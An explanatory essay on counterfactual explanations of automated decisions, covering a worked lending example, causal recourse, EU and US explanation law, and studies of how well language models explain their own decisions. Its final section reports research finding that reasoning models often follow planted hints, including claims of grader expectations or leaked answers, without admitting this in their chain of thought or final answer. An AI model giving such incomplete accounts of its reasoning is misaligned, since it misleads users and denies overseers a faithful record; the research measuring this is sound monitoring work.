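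Wachter and colleagues want people to be told what would have changed a decision so that they can understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. A lender can do this without describing how its software works internally. Even the small neural network in one of their experiments had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would not help an applicant with any of these aims.

An invented lender will serve as the example from here on. It scores applicants with a formula, in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who reaches 76:

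score = income + 2 × savings

One applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 12, so she scores 40 + 2 × 12 = 64 and the lender refuses her. "If your income had been 52, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, because that income would have raised her score to 52 + 2 × 12 = 76.

### Searching for the nearest approved application

The method has its philosophical roots in David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973), in which Lewis asked when a sentence of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true. Roughly, he answered that it is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. For example, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true, even though tailless kangaroos walk on crutches in some possible worlds, because those worlds are too unlike ours to count.

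Lewis started with a changed fact and asked what would follow. Wachter and colleagues start with the result the applicant wanted and search for the smallest change that produces it. If x is her data, f(x) her score and y′ the score she needs, the program looks for edited data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is zero when the edited application scores exactly y′ and grows as the score moves away from that target. The distance d(x, x′) measures the size of the edit, and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts compared with a large edit. The program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again, repeating until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose the program can edit only the applicant's income, and the distance is the change in thousands of pounds.

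| λ | Income found | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 66 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 51 | 75 | Refuse |
| 5 | 51.9 | 75.9 | Refuse |
| Limit as λ grows | 52 | 76 | Approve |

An explanation is valid if the stated change alters the model's output. An income of 51.9 comes very close to the target but doesn't alter the output, so the lender should run its model on the edited application before sending the explanation. One run is enough for a fixed formula, but a language model whose answers vary by chance would need several.

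An explanation has minimality if no smaller change would have altered the output. What counts as smaller depends on how the lender measures distance.

| Measure of distance | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income 40, savings 18 |
| Sum of the squared changes | Income 42.4, savings 16.8 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical spread (here 15 for income, 5 for savings) | Income 52, savings 12 |

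Wachter and colleagues suggest the measure in the last row as a starting point. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Adding up the sizes of the changes without squaring them tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two facts, which are easier to understand, while squaring them first tends to distribute the changes across every fact.

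The choice of distance measure affected which changes were suggested in the experiments. In one, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under the unscaled squared distance, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised the student's grade average to 8.4, far above the top of the scale. Under the recommended measure, it left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

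A small edit can also be useless as an explanation. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier give a different label, although a person would see the same picture. Wachter and colleagues therefore think that whether the edited input could exist matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. Similarly, putting a patient's message in lower case sometimes changed language models' advice. The explanation "If you had used capital letters, the model would have sent you to a doctor" may be true and involve the smallest edit that changes the advice. It reveals an unwarranted change, but it gives the patient no medical reason for the advice.

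### Editing a record and earning more money

The figure of 52 assumes that the applicant's savings stay at 12 when her income rises. In reality, someone who earned more would probably save more. Suppose that savings depend on income in this way:

savings = 0.25 × income + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent or spending habits. When an equation like this describes what causes what, it is called a structural equation, and a set of them forms a structural causal model. Pearl's method for calculating what would have happened in such a model has three steps, which Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, set out for a similar equation:

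1. Abduction: infer from the facts what is particular to this case. The applicant's savings are 12 and a quarter of her income is 10, so her U is 2.
2. Action: set income to a new value, such as 48, whatever would normally determine it.
3. Prediction: calculate everything that follows, keeping U at 2. Her savings become 0.25 × 48 + 2 = 14, and her score becomes 48 + 2 × 14 = 76.

An income of 48 would therefore have been enough. The abduction step makes this a counterfactual in Pearl's sense and not just the prediction of an intervention. If U averages zero across all applicants, giving everyone an income of 48 would produce average savings of 12 and an average score of 72, which is too low. This applicant would pass because she saves 2 more than the average person with her income.

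Computer scientists call the actions a person can take to reverse a decision "recourse". In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued that lenders should look for the easiest action, rather than the smallest edit to the applicant's record that would change the decision. The edited record shows what she would need to have, but not how her actions would get her there.

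In the example, following the explanation would only make her earn 4 more than necessary. In other cases, she could follow it and still be refused. Suppose the only better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, so each extra £1,000 of income lowers her savings by £250. If she moves and earns 52, her savings fall to 9 and her score is 70, so the lender refuses her again.

Recourse has its own weakness, because the lender has to know how her savings would respond to a higher income. If each extra £1,000 of income really adds £150 to savings instead of £250, an income of 48 gives her savings of 13.2 and a score of 74.4, so advice based on the wrong equation would leave her just short. Karimi and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true structural equations, and proposed looking for actions that are likely to succeed.

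Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argue that accurate ones are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use a counterfactual explanation to check their data for errors. The simple edit is correct for that purpose. If the applicant really earned 52 and a clerk typed 40, correcting the record does not change her savings. The right figure is therefore 52 if she is contesting a mistake and 48 if she plans to earn more, and a lender that gives her only one figure should explain which case it applies to.

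### Why a valid explanation may not justify the decision

Counterfactual explanations describe what a decision depends on, whether or not it should. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts others because they are Capricorns. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, "we would have approved you if you had been born in early January" would be a valid explanation, even though the refusal would be indefensible. This explanation would help the applicant contest the decision, so the lender would have good reason to give her a different one.

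Usually, more than one change would have reversed the decision. Here, any combination of income and savings that scores 76 would have been enough, such as an income of 52 with savings of 12, 46 with 15, or 40 with 18. Suppose the lender's formula also gives men 12 extra points. This applicant would then have been approved if she were a man, but the lender can truthfully tell her that an income of 52 would have been enough and never mention her sex.

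Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but that one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In their law school experiment, the same biased network scored all the students, but in the published examples the recommended method changed the race of both Black students to white and never changed the race of the white students. They suggest giving people several different explanations. To find systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of individual decisions. Tests of counterfactual fairness are better suited to that purpose.

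*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Dylan Slack and three colleagues, shows that even several explanations can mislead if someone has tampered with the model. For a complex model, the search for an explanation typically improves the edited application in small steps and stops when no small step helps, so it can miss a much better solution elsewhere. The researchers trained models that seemed to require equally large changes from different groups, and an auditor who looked only at the ordinary explanations would have found nothing wrong. But slightly altering the data of people in a favoured group led the search to much easier changes, in some cases 20 times easier.

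The attack works because it is hard to check that a stated change is the smallest one that would have reversed the decision. One run of the model can show that the change works, but ruling out every smaller change may take an enormous number of runs. Starting the search from several random points, as Wachter and colleagues already did, makes the attack harder, and so does using a simpler model. If the model only adds income to twice savings, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the smallest change exactly. The attack is therefore a reason not to rely on these explanations for complex models that outsiders can't inspect.

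Even an honest lender has to make assumptions about the applicant's life. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined these assumptions in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). One is that the more a value varies across the population, the more easily a person can change it. The distance measure that produced the answer of 52 treats income as easy to change because incomes vary widely. But a nurse on a fixed pay scale might find it far easier to save another £6,000 than to earn another £12,000 a year. Another assumption is that a change affects only the loan, but a second job might leave a parent without childcare.

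The lender's model may also change before the applicant can act. If the threshold rises to 80 while she works towards 76, the lender will refuse her again. A lender could promise to honour the stated target for a fixed period. It could also ask applicants what they are able to change, but Barocas and colleagues point out that respecting people's choices in this way would require the lender to collect more information about their private lives. Offering several options requires less information, though the lender still decides which ones to offer.

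Some edits are hard to interpret. In the law school experiment, the explanation for one Black student was that the predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been "white". Race was a column of zeros and ones in the data, so the edit was easy to make. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue that social categories may not allow this kind of manipulation. A person's race is bound up with their family history and with how other people and institutions have treated them, so it is unclear what else would have been different if the student had been white, and therefore whether the explanation is true.

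The sentence can be defended as a claim about the network, because someone can change the race column, run the network and see the prediction rise. That result gives the student good grounds for a complaint. But the sentence isn't advice, and it doesn't show how the student would have done if they had grown up white.

### What lenders have to explain by law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that the GDPR gives people in her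 position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works and of the result it produced.

The court's support for counterfactual explanations is more cautious. It ruled out simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It said the Austrian court handling the case "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result, so the judgment allows this form of explanation but doesn't require it. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. A lender that mentioned only the income of 52 would probably have to add that savings counted too.

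Lenders often want to keep their formulas secret. Wachter and colleagues present counterfactual explanations as a way to inform people without disclosing the algorithm, but this protects the formula less well when it is simple. An applicant who learns that either 12 more in income or 6 more in savings would have been enough can work out that the lender gives savings twice the weight of income. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

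The EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

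The GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also cover decisions a loan officer makes with the help of an AI score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the consumer group BEUC, argues that the court's reasoning should also guide how companies explain decisions under Article 86.

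It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. But the EU had just postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the postponed classification. The regulation also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, so applicants may have no claim under Article 86 about an older scoring model even after that date.

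In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must either include these in its adverse action notice or tell applicants that they can request them. The applicant in the example might read that her income was "insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender doesn't have to add that 52 would have been enough, so she would learn that her income counted against her but not how much higher it needed to be. Barocas and colleagues criticise both these notices and counterfactual explanations for letting the lender choose which few factors to mention.

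### Can language models work out what would have happened?

An applicant might instead ask a chatbot whether a pay rise would have got her the loan. A reliable answer requires the same three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Miller and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn these steps. They trained small networks on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence contained pairs of x and y values that followed the equation y = βx + u, with a new β for each sequence and a different u for each pair. The network had to predict what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been different.

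In the loan example, the network would be given the incomes and savings of several applicants. It would have to estimate the 0.25 from the group and the 2 from this applicant's own figures, and then predict savings of 14 at an income of 48. Given enough examples, the standard transformer came close to the lowest possible error. A version without attention components did not improve, no matter how many examples it was given.

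The experiment shows that transformers can learn this calculation, but not that commercial chatbots use it to answer questions in ordinary language. The networks were trained only for this task, and its equation gives the exact value of u once β is known.

Zhao and colleagues report that advanced models already do very well on CRASS, a benchmark with questions posed in words. Each item typically describes one event and asks what would have happened without it. They caution that success on such simple items doesn't show that models can do the same with long texts that involve several interacting events or unobserved factors. Many existing tests of causal reasoning also draw on Wikipedia, news or general knowledge, and few use material such as medical records or legal files.

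Unobserved factors are the main difficulty in the loan case too. A current model can easily solve the example once it has both equations, but a real applicant seldom knows the lender's formula and can only estimate how much of a pay rise she would save. If the chatbot guesses those equations, correct arithmetic won't make its answer reliable.

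## Models asked what would have changed their own answer

If a language model makes the lending decision, a refused applicant can ask it what would have changed its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. This avoids having to guess the lender's formula, but the model has to predict its decision on an application it hasn't been given. The lender can check the prediction by submitting the changed application in a new conversation.

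One such run tests whether the explanation is valid but not whether it is minimal. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested both in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using tasks with very few possible inputs.

### Mapping every decision a model makes

In one task, a model uses a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the price is above $1.5 million. There are 1,600 possible houses (20 areas × 5 bedroom counts × 4 bathroom counts × 4 floor counts). In the other tasks, the model uses age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (1,920 possible people), and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 possible patients).

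Each model judged every case, so the researchers had a complete table of its decisions. For any house, they could look up the most similar house that got the opposite answer and find the smallest change that would actually have reversed the model's answer. It didn't matter whether the model was right about house prices, because the explanation was about its own decisions.

To measure the size of a change, the researchers divided the change in each fact by that fact's full range and averaged the results:

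distance = (1/p) × Σ |change in fact k| / range of fact k

where p is the number of facts. Suppose a model puts a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors below $1.5 million, but would put it above that price at 3,500 square feet. Areas run from 500 to 10,000, so the minimal change has a distance of (500/9,500)/4, or 0.013. If the model instead suggests the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.643. The excess distance is the difference, 0.63, on a scale where 1 separates the two most different houses.

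The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They asked each model for any change that would flip its answer and, separately, for the smallest such change. The second request included the distance formula. The table averages the results over the seven models.

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: exactly right |
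|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 14% |

When any change would do, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was much larger than necessary. All of o3's explanations were valid, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time.

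When the models had to give the smallest change that would alter their answer, they usually gave one that was too small. Validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's validity was only 50%, 40% and 32% on the three tasks. The valid explanations were close to minimal, partly because of a selection effect: small changes work only when the original case is already near the decision threshold. A change that is too small is more harmful than one that is too large, because an applicant who raised her income by the stated amount would be refused again.

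### Why the models miss

If the point at which a model's answer changes keeps moving, the model can't report it. To test whether this explains the failures, Mayne and colleagues wrote the income question in 50 different ways and gave every version to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around that point, and 91.4% of the explanations that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. Unstable decisions therefore account for few of the failures, at least for this model and task.

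The trade-off between valid and minimal explanations also persisted at a higher temperature in the main experiment, across 20 rewordings of the request for an explanation, and with three other measures of distance. The paper says it tested the other measures on house prices, but its comparison figures match its income results.

Beckers objects that Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar's earlier evaluation of self-generated counterfactuals is sound only for models whose answers don't vary by chance. The objection has some force for o3, which only runs at a temperature of 1, but less for the other six models, which ran at zero.

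Poor arithmetic can't explain the results for o3 or the two DeepSeek reasoning models either. When the models had to pick the nearest of four houses, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98.6% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have hurt their results.

The models don't seem to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 70B looked for the smallest change to a house that would have changed its answer. The model calculated distances correctly, but it wrote as if some outside system made the decision and never considered what its own answer would be. Prompting it to imagine its own answer to at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would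 say in another conversation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also compares the words a model changes with the words human annotators marked as reasons for the answer, because a valid and minimal change can still involve irrelevant evidence.

### Asking for a small change to a medical case

With medical text, researchers have to judge less exactly whether a change is the smallest possible, because nobody can list every possible patient chart. Purkayastha and colleagues gave six models 150 medical exam questions each and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a particular wrong option correct. Each model then answered its own edited questions. The researchers counted an attempt as valid if the model switched to the target option and the change was plausible and limited.

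The heparin and bowel-inflammation examples came from this test. MedGemma 27B proposed doubling the heparin patient's weight to make 3,000 units the right dose. GPT-4o mini proposed changing the bowel-inflammation patient's sex to make a different biopsy finding correct, but the attempt failed because the model's answer stayed the same.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid (25.3%).

| Model | Exam questions right | Valid changes |
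|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |

DeepSeek's model answered exam questions more accurately than GPT-4o mini but produced fewer than half as many valid changes. In 57.3% of the failures the answer stayed the same, which resembles the house-price edits that were too small. Another 26.0% changed too much of the case, and 15.5% restated the target answer without changing the clinical facts.

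Some of the failures were probably unavoidable, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer. In the heparin question, that was 3,000 units. If the option of 30 units had come first, the patient would have had to weigh 1 kg. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers may have changed, or failed to change, by chance.

No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 attempts and MedGemma judged the other 63. The definition of validity doesn't require the new answer to be medically correct, so a model could pass by making a plausible edit and then answering the edited question wrongly. The 25.3% is best read as a rough sign that these models struggle with the task, not as a measure of their clinical reasoning.

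### Predicting a model from its explanation

Most explanations give reasons rather than an altered case, and a reader uses those reasons to predict what the model would say about other cases. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader do this. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure it for free-text explanations.

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it answers.

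Chen and colleagues found such cases in GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, the model answered yes, explaining that people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. When people could infer the answer to a general-knowledge question from a model's explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave that answer about 80% of the time. The researchers call this share precision.

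People could not tell which explanations were informative from how convincing they sounded. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible human raters found it was only about 0.02, while the correlation between raters was about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict its behaviour.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone who knew only the model's original answer might also predict many of its other answers, for instance by assuming they would all match it.

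### How much the explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It shares its first-named author with the house-price study but reaches a more favourable conclusion.

The models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, predicting whether an employee would leave, and choosing whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. The researchers paired each question with a similar one, giving 7,000 pairs. Outside the driving dilemmas, the second question came from an existing record that differed from the first in at most two facts. Using existing records avoids the impossible patients that automatic edits can create.

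Five other AI models, the predictors, saw the first question and the tested model's answer to it. They guessed its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

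All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had gains of 28.4%, well below the small Gemma model's gain.

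The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain there was −30.4%.

The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were right about 78–79% of the time without explanations and improved by about 5 percentage points with them, while the three weaker ones improved by 11 to 12. The normalised gains were roughly 23–24% for the stronger predictors and 33–36% for the weaker ones, so an observer who already predicts the model well learns less from its explanations.

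The explanations helped partly by making the predictors less likely to assume wrongly that a changed fact would change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3 32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. Almost any sensible explanation might have that effect, whether or not it reflected how the tested model reached its answer.

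### Explanations written by other models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether the source of an explanation matters by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If models have privileged access to their own workings, their own explanations should help the predictors more than the replacements do.

| Family (three models each) | Gain, model's own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
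|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were slightly better than another model's in every family. Those from another model produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on anything special a model can report about itself.

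One case shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave most weight to the fact that she had worked there for less than three years. Claude gave most weight to her pay and position, which were low for her age and degree. In a second version of the case, she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these answers right when they used each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

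Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models have any such access. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no record of how it reached its answer. The small advantage in the table is evidence against the strongest form of this view, because an explanation unconnected to the model's own tendencies should do no better than an outsider's.

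It is weaker evidence of introspection, because the replacement explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the tested model's past decisions. A model that generally gives weight to length of service will tend to mention it in its explanations too, even without examining its own workings. Models that reason before answering could also draw on that written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models don't produce any and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Training a second model on the first one's answers before comparing the two gives a more direct test of privileged access.

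### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. That label is somewhat too strong, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, and some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

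In one driving dilemma, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle against active harm and then broke it in the same way. Both models chose the men's deaths each time, which a reader would not expect from either explanation.

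Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and cited her occupation but not her race or marital status. When the woman was Black and divorced, with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had left out something important, but the example doesn't show whether race or marital status mattered, because both changed at once.

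Despite such cases, the wider results don't support the idea that models mainly hide social bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age differed. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated but legitimate evidence.

Chance explains only part of the shortfall. Each model answered each question once, and no predictor could be right every time if the model's answers vary. To estimate this limit, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer. That gain was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%.

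Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related objection to many tests that alter a model's input. An answer may change because of randomness or a trivial difference in wording, and the change is then wrongly treated as a failure of the explanation. The ideal predictor accounts only for the randomness. In these tasks a fixed template kept the wording nearly constant, so wording is probably a smaller problem than in tests that rewrite free text.

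### Do people gain as much as other models?

The predictors in that study were all AI models, but explanations are usually meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after reading its explanation of a related answer.

The explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The normalised gain is about 5%.

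The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. For some alterations, they asked language models to write related questions. Others were pragmatic edits, controlled changes inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what speakers expect of one another in conversation. A pragmatic edit can change a quantity (turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"), replace a key term with a related one, add background facts or deny something the question takes for granted. People's accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on the pragmatic edits. On the questions written by language models, it changed by between −2 and +1 points.

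AI judges gained far more on similar questions, about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Some of that gain may have come from guessing more often, since the judges first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas the volunteers always had to guess. The judges' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with AI judges may not carry over to people. But the human study was small and tested an older model on general-knowledge questions.

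The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped more when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. When an explanation didn't address a new condition, the volunteers had to guess, and sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

Explanations of open-ended advice may be less informative still. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the points in GPT-4 Turbo's explanations reappeared in its responses to similar requests. About 80% or more did when it summarised news, but only 51% to 59% did when it gave medical suggestions. The medical figures are uncertain because the program that split explanations into separate points did so correctly only 57% of the time.

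### How both Mayne papers can be right

One paper finds that models can't identify the point at which their own decisions would change, and the other finds that models' explanations help predict what they will decide. These findings are compatible because the tasks require different kinds of knowledge.

Suppose a model predicts heart disease in a patient whose systolic blood pressure is 170, and would do so at any reading of 150 or more. It says high blood pressure was the main reason. From this, an observer can predict that the model would give the opposite answer for the same patient with a reading of 120, without knowing the threshold. But if the table lists readings in steps of ten, the model must name exactly 140 to give a minimal counterfactual. A reading of 160 wouldn't change its answer, and 110 would be a larger change than necessary. The model can therefore correctly identify which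 fact matters and in which direction, but still fail to give the minimal counterfactual.

Exact thresholds also mattered less in the later study, because Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped numbers into broad bands, such as normal or high cholesterol. A changed fact moved into a different band instead of shifting by a few units. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues used finer steps and asked for the exact point where the answer flipped.

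The studies also set different standards for success. A gain of 35% counts as a positive result, although it means the explanation removed only about a third of the predictors' errors. A counterfactual explanation that nearly succeeds gets no credit.

The two papers have no models in common, so newer models might also be better at identifying what would have changed their answers. The earlier study gives little reason to expect this, since its more capable models did no better overall. Settling the question would require testing current models on complete tables.

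In the meantime, a lender can find the point at which the model's decision changes without relying on the model's own estimate. If the model's explanation gives an applicant's savings as the main reason for refusal, the lender can choose savings as the fact to vary and raise that figure in small steps, rerunning the model each time until it approves.

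## Hints in the question and whether the reasoning admits them

A model's explanation can also leave out something in the prompt that changed its answer. To test for this, researchers add a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the cue's influence.

The model answers a multiple-choice question without a cue, then again with a cue that names a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the researchers count the answer as influenced. The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. But some switches happen by chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to disclose. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) released a filter that makes such estimates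 less sensitive to noisy questions.

Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the answer was always option A. Models then tended to choose A for a new question too, and they justified it in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cues that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

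### Why disclosure rates vary so much

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of cue. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model uses explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

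The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge. The table gives the rates for five cues as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and by a keyword search, with a panel of three models deciding the cases where the search found nothing.

| What the cue claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
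| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the keyword search and Claude is largest for the professor hint. The keyword search accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then argue for B as if it had reached that answer independently.

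People who see only a model's final answer are even less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

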